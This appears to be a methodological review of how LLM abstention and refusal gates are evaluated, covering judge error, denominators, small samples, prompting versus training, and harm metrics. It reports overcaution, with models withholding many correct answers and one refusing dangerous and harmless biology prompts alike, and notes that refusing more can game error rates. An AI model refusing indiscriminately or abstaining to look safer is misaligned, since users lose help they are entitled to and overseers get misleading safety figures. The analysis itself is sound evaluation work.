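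Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge and check it against people on a sample. *PhantomBench* (2026) checked its judge of abstention on 120 replies with four human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators at least as often as they agreed with one another. Fischer and colleagues checked a small model that judges whether a source supports a claim. Its AUROC was 0.950 on question answering but 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two kinds of text, so evaluators should check a judge on the kind of answer it will label. Neither check tested judgments of harm, which are probably harder to make.

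Harmful answers are usually rare, and this makes even a good judge misleading. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among the 800 answers from Gate B, it would flag 27 of the 30 harmful answers and about 39 of the 770 harmless ones. The reported answered harm would be 8.2% instead of 3.75%. For Gate A it would be 7.1% instead of 2.5%, so the gap between the gates would look much smaller in relative terms. If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula corrects the average:

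true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For Gate B, this gives (0.082 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.75%. Estimating the detection rate requires enough harmful examples, and a random sample of 120 answers from Gate B would contain only four or five. The evaluator should therefore add extra answers that seem likely to be harmful, and allow for this oversampling when calculating the rates.

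### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Coverage should be high on questions that have an answer and low on those that don't, so a pooled figure can hide both unnecessary abstentions and answers that should have been withheld. Fischer and colleagues asked 50 questions twice, once with the source paper in the collection and once without it. The assistant, running on Qwen3.8, answered 29 of the 50 with the paper present and 4 with it removed. The pooled coverage of 33% would suggest that the system declines too often, but most of its abstentions were appropriate because the paper was missing.

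A low abstention rate on unanswerable questions can also go unnoticed. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) examined a system that extracts clauses from contracts. For 2,938 questions, the contract did not contain the clause in question, but the system returned at least one passage for 1,335 of them (45.4%, interval 43.3% to 47.9%). For six types of clause, it returned a passage every time the clause was absent, including all 95 such questions about non-disparagement clauses.

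Reports should give abstention rates on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a system that abstains on everything will have a high rate on the unanswerable ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one increased abstention for every model, but the increase was statistically clear for only two. The change between the two conditions is better evidence that a model detected the missing answer than the abstention rate in either one.

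Rates on unanswerable questions also need a stated denominator. Andrew made 2,000 notes with the evidence about timing removed or masked, and reports an "unsafe-answer rate" for each gate. The name suggests harm, but it means wrong answers divided by all the altered notes. A gate built on a Mistral language model answered 331 of these notes, of which about 160 were correct and 171 wrong. The same 171 errors can produce four rates:

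| Denominator | Notes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All altered notes | 2,000 | 8.6% |
| Notes with a timing phrase masked, or a notice that it was missing | 1,000 | 17.1% |
| Notes with a timing phrase masked | 421 | 40.6% |
| Notes the gate answered | 331 | 51.7% |

The first rate is low partly because 1,000 of the 2,000 notes were the same short text, stating that the timing was not documented. The gate abstained on all of them, but this amounts to one test repeated 1,000 times. Andrew publishes the breakdown as well as the overall figure, so readers can see where the errors occurred. A correct answer did not count as unsafe, even when Andrew had labelled the evidence as unavailable and the model may only have guessed.

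### Tests with few errors

If a system shows 20 answers and none is harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its true harm rate is 13.9%. The ungated model in the example has an answered harm of 6%, and it would produce 20 harmless answers in a row 29% of the time, so this result can't distinguish a good gate from no gate. When no answers are harmful, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so a bound of 1% requires about 300 answers. In one of Wagner's tests, one error among 51 answered groups of questions gave an upper bound of 9.0% on the true error rate.

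As with certified thresholds, the sample size should count only independent observations. Sethi ran 90 trials in a simulated house and found that a method for checking doubtful actions changed none of the outcomes. The trials covered only 26 distinct set-ups, so the upper limit on the method's true effect was 10.9 percentage points. Bootstrapping, a common way to compute intervals by resampling the observed results, would have given an interval containing only zero, because every observed difference was zero.

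A test can also contain too few errors to show that any mechanism works. Sethi used 60 school mathematics problems to study methods that detect and replace doubtful answers. In a paired comparison, only problems whose outcome changes count as evidence. If all d changes are improvements, the p-value is 2 × (½)^d, which is 0.125 for four changes and 0.031 for six. The model had made only four errors, so a method that corrected all of them would still have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. In the main comparison, three of the methods never replaced an answer on these problems, so their results could not show whether replacement works. Sethi recommends reporting both the number of initial errors and how often the mechanism acted, and admits to not having checked the number of initial errors before running the study.

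It is more useful to compare an abstention gate with a random gate that withholds the same share of answers than with no gate. A gate can remove harmful answers but not add them, so total harm will nearly always be lower than with no gate. If a gate withholds a share w of the answers and stops all m harmful ones, a random gate would do the same with a probability of about w^m. At 80% coverage, this is 20% for one harmful answer and 4% for two. At 50% coverage, even a perfect result is convincing only if there were at least five harmful answers to stop.

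Real gates need more harmful answers in the test, because they miss some of them. Gate B stops half of the harmful answers, compared with a fifth for a random gate. If the test contains 10 harmful answers, stopping five is just enough to distinguish a gate from a random one (p = 0.03), and a gate as good as Gate B has more than a one-in-three chance of stopping fewer than five. Finding 10 harmful answers takes about 170 questions at a harm rate of 6% and about 10,000 at 0.1%.

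## Is it better to teach a model to abstain or to filter its answers?

Medical tests suggest that models rarely abstain when they should, so an operator may need special training or a filter. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "I abstain", so every medical option was wrong. The instructions presented abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

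In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed information from each question rather than removing the correct option. They used 1,007 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. A language model identified the most important fact in each question and rewrote the question without it. They then tested models on the complete and incomplete versions, with and without an option to abstain.

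Annotators reviewed a sample of 50 questions answered by Qwen models, labelled the incomplete versions of 49, and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of these. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11, so 5 of their 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. But abstaining at random would have been appropriate 78% of the time, and seven abstentions are too few to show that the models do better than that.

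This test may understate what the models can do. The basic prompt said that only one option was correct and asked for the model's "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstaining. Removing the key fact also barely changed the typical model's accuracy, so some answers that the annotators wanted withheld probably matched the exam key. Still, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect on how often the models abstained, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less when they reasoned at length.

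### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. The prompt in *I-CALM* includes a request for a confidence figure with each answer, a score for each outcome, and five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. These points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

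On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, the results were:

| Model | Plain prompt: coverage | Plain prompt: answered error | Full prompt: coverage | Full prompt: answered error | Confidence threshold, same coverage: answered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97.0% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
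| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt reduced the answered error rate by getting the models to withhold wrong answers, without making them more knowledgeable. If the best guesses requested after each abstention count as answers, the published rates imply that GPT-5 mini got about 54% of all questions wrong with the plain prompt and 55% with the full one. The figures are 44% and 46% for Gemini, and 69% and 73% for Llama.

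The last column of the table shows the results for a simple filter that uses only the model's stated confidence. *I-CALM* reports an average improvement of 28.7% over this filter in abstention quality, defined as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. Most of that average comes from Llama 3 8B, which scored 78% higher than with the filter. Gemini scored 16% higher and GPT-5 mini 8% lower. For these two newer models, the full prompt and the simple filter work about equally well.

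Prompts also give the operator only rough control over coverage. Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain produced coverage of 70.4% with Gemini, 29.0% with GPT-5 mini and 0.2% with Llama. With GPT-5 mini, removing the points from the full prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the error rate among answered questions from 36% to 43%. Removing the request for confidence reduced coverage to 25% and led the model to withhold many more correct answers.

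The model responded to changes in the points, but not as the cost rule requires. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. Under the cost rule, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate among its answers was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% before the change. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 reduced that error rate to 28.5%. The model should then have stopped answering altogether, because no answer could earn more than 1 point, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

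### Answering better and withholding better

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, software scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2026, scores a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares TruthRL training with filters applied to the original models, before that training. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions (PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries). Averaged over the nine pairings of model and question set, TruthRL had an error rate of 26.9% on the questions it answered, compared with 31.3% for a filter based on semantic entropy at the same coverage.

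This could mean that TruthRL is better at deciding when to abstain, or just that it gives better answers. To separate the two, suppose the original model gets a share r₀ of all questions wrong. A method that answers a share c of the questions then has this answered error rate:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans measures how much the answers improved. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the rejection precision, the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. If two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, any difference in error must come from G_ans or G_dis.

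In the example with 1,000 questions, the model without a gate got 300 wrong. Gate B withheld 200 answers, of which 140 were wrong. Suppose a trained model also abstains on 200 questions, 140 of which the original model got wrong. On the remaining questions, it corrects 50 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones:

| | Gate B | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without abstention | 300 | 300 |
| Errors withheld | 140 | 140 |
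| Net errors corrected | 0 | 40 |
| Errors shown | 160 | 120 |
| r₀/c | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| G_ans | 0% | 5% |
| ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis | 0.25 × 70% = 17.5% | 0.25 × 70% = 17.5% |
| Answered error rate | 20% | 15% |

The trained model makes fewer errors, but it is no better than Gate B at choosing which answers to withhold. Gate B would need a rejection precision of 90% to match the trained model's error rate by filtering alone.

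The real results follow a similar pattern:

| Method | Average rejection precision |
|---|---|
| Random gate (implied by the published rates) | about 55% |
| Token probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL seems to abstain much better than a filter based on token probability, but it has no such advantage over one based on semantic entropy. Its remaining lead came from better answers, as G_ans averaged 5.1% and was positive in all nine pairings.

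If anything, this calculation may overstate the quality of TruthRL's abstentions, because it is based on the original model's answers. Training might have taught the model the correct answer to a question on which it still abstained. That abstention would count as a success even though it withheld a correct answer.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If abstention training helps because it improves the model's answers, a developer could train the model only to answer well and use a filter to decide when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* calls this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The training reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

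The researchers compared TAPS with TruthRL and two other ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning trains on correct answers followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the original model got the question right. UCPO uses reinforcement learning like TruthRL, but adjusts the value of abstaining during training. All the methods used the same starting models and training questions. The average answered error rates were:

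| Abstention training method | Error after abstention training | Original model with entropy filter | TAPS with entropy filter | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Each row uses the coverage of the abstention-trained model, so error rates are comparable only within a row. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the original model's answers, which did not require any further training of that model.

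TruthRL is a stronger competitor. The researchers trained three versions of it with different rewards for abstaining, which gave 27 comparisons with TAPS. With a probe as its filter, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of them, and its average error rate across all 27 was 1.5 percentage points lower. That lead depends on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. With this model, TAPS had the lower error rate in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points. With the other two models, it had the lower error rate in 8 of 18, and its average was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

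Marking errors probably don't explain these results. The language model that marked the answers agreed with human annotators on 91% of 300 sampled responses. It accepted only one response that the annotators had not marked correct, and most of its other mistakes were marking correct answers wrong.

Accuracy training can also damage the filter. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but with Llama-3.1-8B it often made token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. A probe refitted to the trained model was less affected. An operator who retrains a model should therefore test the filter again and choose a new threshold.

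### Controlling coverage after training

An operator can change a filter's coverage at any time by moving its threshold. Changing TruthRL's coverage requires training another model with a different reward for abstaining, and even this had little effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, a reward of −0.5 for abstaining should make the model answer when it is more than 25% sure. That threshold should rise to 50% with a reward of 0 and to 75% with a reward of +0.5.

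In eight of the nine pairings, coverage differed by no more than 5 percentage points across these three versions. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, where coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, even though the increase was meant to lower it.

The researchers also tried more extreme rewards with Qwen2.5-7B. When abstentions and errors received the same penalty, the model answered nearly everything. Raising the reward for abstaining slightly, to −0.9 points, caused a sudden drop in coverage, and raising it further made little difference.

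Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found similarly weak control with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They stated a required confidence t in each prompt and used it in the training reward. The reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, which is the cost rule with a threshold of t. Raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the trained model's coverage on TriviaQA by only 2.0 points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in a version whose training reward did not depend on t, so including t in the reward made no visible difference.

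One possible cause is that this training compares each response with the other responses to the same question. If they are all answers, raising t lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. Raising t therefore affects training only when some responses are answers and others are abstentions. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this explains all of their results.

### Training the filter instead

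Terven and colleagues also left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate filter. They collected 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 questions and marked each as right or wrong. They then added a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model and taught it to predict, from a question and answer, whether the answer was right. The comparison filter used the original model's P(True), recalibrated on 500 other questions. Both filters judged the same answers:

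| Dataset | Required confidence | Original filter: coverage | Original filter: answered error | Trained filter: coverage | Trained filter: answered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% (2 answers) | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% (1 answer) | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

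Averaged over the two settings, the trained filter raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the stricter setting, where the original filter showed only 2 of 2,000 answers. Both were correct, while the single answer it showed on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, was wrong. One or two answers are too few to measure a filter's error rate reliably. The comparison at 0.65 on TriviaQA is more useful because the two filters had nearly the same coverage. The trained filter let through over a quarter fewer errors there.

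The improvement came from ranking the answers better, which raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.85. Using the same 8,000 marked answers only to rescale the original score did not help. The trained filter also ranked answers better on NQ-Open, which neither filter had been fitted on, but both filters averaged below zero points there, which is worse than always abstaining.

Reinforcement learning did worse than the trained filter. The best of four versions answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 22.1%. It averaged 0.009 points per question, compared with 0.024 for the original filter and 0.042 for the trained one. The comparison is uneven, however, because each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and the filter was trained on 2,000. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, and none of the planned comparisons showed a clear difference between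 versions. Each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, while training a filter took under 40 minutes.

In this study, software marked an answer correct only if it matched a listed reference after minor formatting changes. A reviewer checked 150 responses with ChatGPT's help and found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these labels barely changed the trained filter's advantage on TriviaQA, but the reviewer did not check most responses.

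### The case for training

Other methods train a model to answer selectively. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* describes SelectLLM, which includes abstention in fine-tuning and optimises the model's performance on the questions it answers. The paper reports significantly better results than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and the medical test MedConceptsQA, while keeping accuracy high.

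*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reduce AURC, the average error rate over all coverages. It reports a better balance of error and coverage than several baselines, on tasks like those in training and on different ones. This approach could avoid TruthRL's fixed coverage. AURC depends on how the answers are ranked, so training on it should produce a score with an adjustable threshold.

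These results support training for selective answering, but some of the gains could come from better answers, as they did for TruthRL. The most informative baseline would be a model trained only for accuracy and paired with a strong filter. Outperforming that baseline at the same coverage would be much clearer evidence that learning to abstain had helped.

Abstention training can also be useful alongside a filter. In a test with Qwen3-8B, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* applied a probe to the answers that TruthRL gave. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but did worse at higher coverage. On TriviaQA, the two were about equal. The probe could only reduce coverage further, because TruthRL had produced no answer to the questions it declined.

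A model trained to abstain needs no separate scoring step. But operators who can train their own model and read its hidden states have good reason to try accuracy training with a probe first, because it performed at least as well on average and lets them adjust coverage. They can also set a stricter threshold for medication questions, or add a separate harm score, without retraining the answering model.

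## Why does lower harm among answered questions not show a safety gain?

Gate A reduces answered harm from 6% to 2.5%. Even if both figures are exact, the service may not be safer. A service is safer if fewer of the people who ask it something come to harm, and answered harm covers only the people who got an answer.

### What a fall in answered harm shows

A random gate lowers total harm but, on average, doesn't lower answered harm. If a gate lowers answered harm by more than luck would explain, without altering the answers, it must be withholding harmful answers at a higher rate than harmless ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports the same kind of selection, for errors rather than harm, with a probe that can stop a model partway through its reasoning. For both models and both datasets tested, the attempts that the probe stopped would have ended in a wrong answer more often than the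 model's attempts overall.

*I-CALM* warns that a model can reduce the error rate among its answers "simply by refusing more often". This works only if the model is more likely to refuse questions it would get wrong. But even a model with a modest ability to spot its own errors can lower the rate a good deal by refusing most questions.

Choosing which answers to show doesn't make any of them safer. The 800 answers that Gate A lets through are identical to the ones the service would have shown without it. Someone who asks about a general matter has a 2.5% chance of getting a harmful answer with or without the gate. The gate affects only the 200 people who asked about medication. They avoid 40 harmful answers and lose 150 correct ones, and whether they are better off depends on what they do when they get no answer.

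Total harm is better evidence of a safety gain than harm among answered questions, because it covers everyone who asked. Gate A cuts total harm from 6% to 2%, so 40 fewer people receive a harmful answer. But a low figure can't be enough by itself, because switching the service off would cut total harm to zero.

Replacing one system with another can lower the share of answers that are harmful while raising the total number of harmful answers. Suppose an old service answers 400 of 1,000 questions and 20 of the answers are harmful, while its replacement answers 900 and 36 are harmful. The share of harmful answers falls from 5% to 4%, but the replacement gives 16 more harmful answers.

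A fall in harm among answered questions also doesn't show that the operator chose the right gate, since another gate might stop more harm while answering just as many questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared models' own decisions to abstain with a P(True) gate at the same coverage. On average, the models declined more correct answers than the gate did, by 0.068 on the paper's measure (interval 0.012 to 0.122). This result is fragile, because the difference ranged from −0.290 to +0.188 across models and averaged only 0.013 in one robustness check.

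### A different mix of questions

If a service handles several topics, its answered harm is a weighted average:

answered harm = Σ sₜ × hₜ

Here sₜ is the share of answered questions that concern topic t, and hₜ is the share of answers on that topic that are harmful. For the invented service:

- without a gate: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6%
- with Gate A: 1 × 2.5% = 2.5%

Only each topic's share of the answered questions changed, while accuracy on answered questions fell slightly. An evaluator can detect this kind of shift by calculating the harm rate separately for each topic. If the rate within every remaining topic is the same before and after, the whole fall in harm comes from the change in the mix of questions. The same effect accounted for roughly half of the accuracy gain from Julka's three checks.

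The mix of questions can also change because some users leave. If the 200 people with medication questions learn that the service won't answer them and stop asking, its coverage rises from 80% to 100%, even though it gives the same 800 answers as before.

Surgery has a similar problem. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey of cardiac surgeons in New York, where heart bypass results are public. Of those surveyed, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta, whose results would not be publicly reported. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away the riskiest patients, without operating any better. Surgeons know that others will see the rate. A gate has no motive to improve its results, but a developer who expects readers to judge a product by its harm among answered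 questions has a reason to drop the hardest topics.

### The correct answers that a gate withholds

Answered error rates can favour a system that has given up most of its useful answers. *I-CALM* reports results for GPT-5 mini with three prompts on PopQA. Converted to counts per 1,000 questions, they are:

| Prompt | Answered error | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
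| Plain | 53.3% | 453 | 517 |
| Full *I-CALM* prompt | 35.5% | 364 | 200 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 22.0% | 226 | 64 |

The simple prompt has by far the lowest error rate among answered questions, but it caused the model to withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% for the full prompt. The full prompt also scores better on *I-CALM*'s measure of abstention quality (0.444 against 0.345). However, moving from the full prompt to the simple one removes about 136 wrong answers and 138 correct ones, so the simple prompt is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

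Abstention can remove more useful answers than the scoring suggests. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports 378 withdrawn answers, of which 205 counted as wrong. Only 71 of those 205 had no word in common with the reference answer. If the other 134 would have satisfied the person asking, fewer than one in five withdrawals stopped a wrong answer.

But some of the correct answers a gate withholds are lucky guesses. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models true-or-false questions with an extra option, "Unknown". Across six pairings of model and dataset, a 10-point rise in abstention went with a 5.6-point drop in accuracy. If the accuracy figure counts abstentions as wrong, the models would have got about 56% of those questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Users lose little when a gate withholds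 such answers, because nobody could have relied on them.

### Severity and small samples

A rate that counts all harmful answers equally can fall while the worst ones remain. Suppose each of the 40 harmful medication answers would cause at most a mild rash, while 5 of the 20 harmful general answers could kill someone, for example through bad advice about a gas leak. Gate A then removes only minor harm. The share of life-threatening answers among those shown rises from 0.5% (5 of 1,000) to 0.625% (5 of 800), even though the rate of harm among answered questions falls by more than half.

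Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested how well a model's error rate predicts the severity of its errors, using 10,000 questions, 21 open-weight models and a severity scale from 0 to 4. Wang summarised each model's errors with a slope b, a measure borrowed from seismology. The number of errors at or above severity s falls roughly in proportion to 10^(−b·s), so each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer when b = 1 but only about three times rarer when b = 0.5. Error rate explained about a third of the variation in b between models. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because severe errors are rare and the slopes are hard to estimate. Wang compared models, not gates, but a gate that withholds certain kinds of error could also change the balance between mild and severe ones.

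An average severity score can also hide critical harms. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of an assistant for maternal health, experts rated the worst plausible harm from 59 answers on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (critical). The mean was 1.24, which could come from about 14 answers rated 2 or about 7 rated 3, with the rest rated 1. The second case would be far more alarming. *MATRI* therefore also counts serious problems separately, with intervals. Two of the 59 answers had serious factual errors, a rate of 3.4% (interval about 0.9% to 11.5%). The experts didn't regard either error as a safety problem.

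A stricter gate leaves fewer answers from which to estimate a rate. When Fischer and colleagues gave their assistant questions about invented references or missing papers, it correctly declined nearly all of them. The researchers consider the error rates among the three to seven answers left in each group too uncertain to interpret. Even if all seven answers in the largest group had been right, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate would have been 35%. If a system answers nothing, the rate is zero divided by zero, and Andrew treats answered accuracy as undefined. An evaluator who recorded answered harm as 0% instead would give the best possible score to a system that never answers.

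### When a refusal counts as a safe answer

Some evaluations give every refusal a harm score of zero and then average over all questions. This average reflects total harm, but a reader may mistake it for evidence about the answers alone.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) defines a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question gets a perfect truthfulness score. The benchmark therefore also scores whether answers are informative. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, counts a result as non-harmful if the model refuses or its output gets the lowest risk rating. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of its non-harmful results were refusals. This scoring suits *UniSAFE* because refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request. It would be misleading for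 ordinary questions, where a refusal can leave someone without help they need.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, measured how large the distortion can be. They retrained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to judge when a question about social groups calls for recognising a real difference between them. The retraining also ended the model's abstentions. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 prompts that often contain hate speech, the original model abstained 31.5% of the time and the retrained one never did. An automatic hate-speech score rose by 61.9%, which suggests that the retraining had made the model much worse:

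| Prompts | Original model | Retrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,728 | 0.0420 | 0.0680 | +61.9% |
| The 2,554 that the original answered | 0.0650 | 0.0680 | +4.6% |

Almost all of the difference disappears on the prompts that both models answered. The original model's overall score was 0.0420. It would have been 0.0650 without the refusals, so they must have been included in the calculation with low scores. Pan and colleagues, who call abstention a confounder, explain the effect slightly differently, writing that abstention lowers harm scores by removing outputs from the evaluation.

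The refusals also made one improvement look smaller than it was. A separate score for toxic language fell by about 40% across all prompts, but by 52% on the prompts that both models answered.

Restricting the comparison in this way excludes prompts that the original model did not answer. Any classifier errors also affect the result. Among the replies whose hate scores rose most, human reviewers judged 83% to be arguments against hate speech or neutral mentions of a group, and only 7.8% to be hateful.

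A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a model refuses the right questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, some more dangerous than others. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished them better than Claude Opus 4.7 did and refused about half as often.

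### Chain-of-Self-Questioning

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) studies a prompting method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning and reports enough detail to work out what the system gave up for a lower error rate. Before answering, the model assesses its knowledge by listing the pieces of information it needs and stating a claim and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each one. Software averages the confidence figures. If the average reaches a threshold, set at 90% for the main results, the model answers using the claims that passed. Otherwise the system abstains.

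Şenol tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the baseline, each model had to think silently and then pick an option, with no chance to abstain. The averages were:

| Rate | Baseline | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 87.6% |
| Answered accuracy | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| Wrong answers / all questions | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Correct answers / all questions | 86.9% | 78.6% |

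Şenol emphasises that wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, a relative reduction of 32.1%. Accuracy on answered questions rose and wrong answers fell for all 11 models. But any kind of withholding would reduce the share of all questions answered wrongly. A random gate with the same 87.6% coverage would have reduced it to about 11.5%. That accounts for 1.6 of the 4.2 points, and the method itself accounts for the other 2.6.

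Those 2.6 points reflect both better selection and changed answers, because the method gives the model a list of claims that the baseline lacked. A calculation like the one in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* can separate the two effects. The baseline was wrong on 31.3% of the questions on which the method abstained. Withholding those answers and changing nothing else would have left about 9.3% of all questions with a wrong answer. Changed answers therefore contributed less than half a point, and selection contributed the rest. This split is approximate, because the 31.3% is an average over models that abstained at very different rates.

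So the method does select, since random abstentions would have matched a baseline error only 13.1% of the time. But the other 68.7% of its abstentions were on questions that the baseline answered correctly. Correct answers fell by 8.3 points, about twice the fall in wrong ones. Under the cost rule, with abstention worth 0, the change in points per 100 questions is:

4.2k − 8.3

This is positive only if k is above about 2, so an operator who considers an error as bad as a correct answer is good would do better without the method.

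The break-even value of k, the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a correct answer, also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the method removed 2.2 points of errors and 3.3 points of correct answers compared with the baseline, so it was a net benefit if k was above 1.5. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% removed another 1.6 points of errors and about 4.6 points of correct answers, so that increase was a net benefit only if k was above about 2.9.

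The models differ even more:

| Model | Wrong: baseline | Wrong: random gate, same coverage | Wrong: self-questioning | Correct answers lost | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 19.7% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 10.8 points | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 17.7% | 13.5% | 8.0% | 14.3 points | 1.5 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 10.8% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 6.1 points | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 6.3 points | 3.5 |

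The method did least for the two models that made the fewest errors. With GPT-5.5, it removed only about one point more than a random gate would have.

Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. When Şenol asked the models to answer directly, eight of the 11, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. Models of such different ability would not normally score almost the same. They may share misconceptions, or some of the reference answers may be wrong or disputed. In the second case, abstaining on those questions would lower the measured error rate without protecting anyone.

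Şenol did not test a version of the baseline that could abstain. The results therefore can't show whether listing and rating pieces of information works better than a simple confidence threshold at the same coverage. This also leaves it unclear whether the method justifies using several queries per question when the baseline uses one.

The trade-off was much better in a second test, on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions. Averaged over five models, wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions at 83% coverage, while a random gate would have left 34.2%. Correct answers fell only from 58.8% to about 55.6%, so the method is a net benefit if k is above roughly 0.23, which includes people who mind an error far less than they value a correct answer. The baseline was wrong much more often than in the first test, so the method had more errors to catch. Some of the improvement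 may also come from better answers. Şenol treats this test as secondary because it was smaller and harder to mark.

Neither test measured harm, and the study counts all errors equally. The effect on safety could be close to zero if the 4.2 points of errors removed were mostly harmless, or much larger than we would expect from the error rate if they included most of the dangerous ones.

### When the trade is worth making

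Şenol argues that abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than a referral, and compares it to a doctor sending a patient to a specialist. The TruthfulQA results support this for grave errors. If an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, abstaining gains 42 − 8.3, or about 34 points per 100 questions. In that case, the fact that most abstentions withheld correct answers would not be a good reason to reject the method.

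Referral can improve the trade further, because the person may still get a good answer from someone else. Let v be the value of an abstention, including whatever help follows. The method abstains on about 12.3% of the questions, so it pays off when:

4.2k + 12.3v > 8.3

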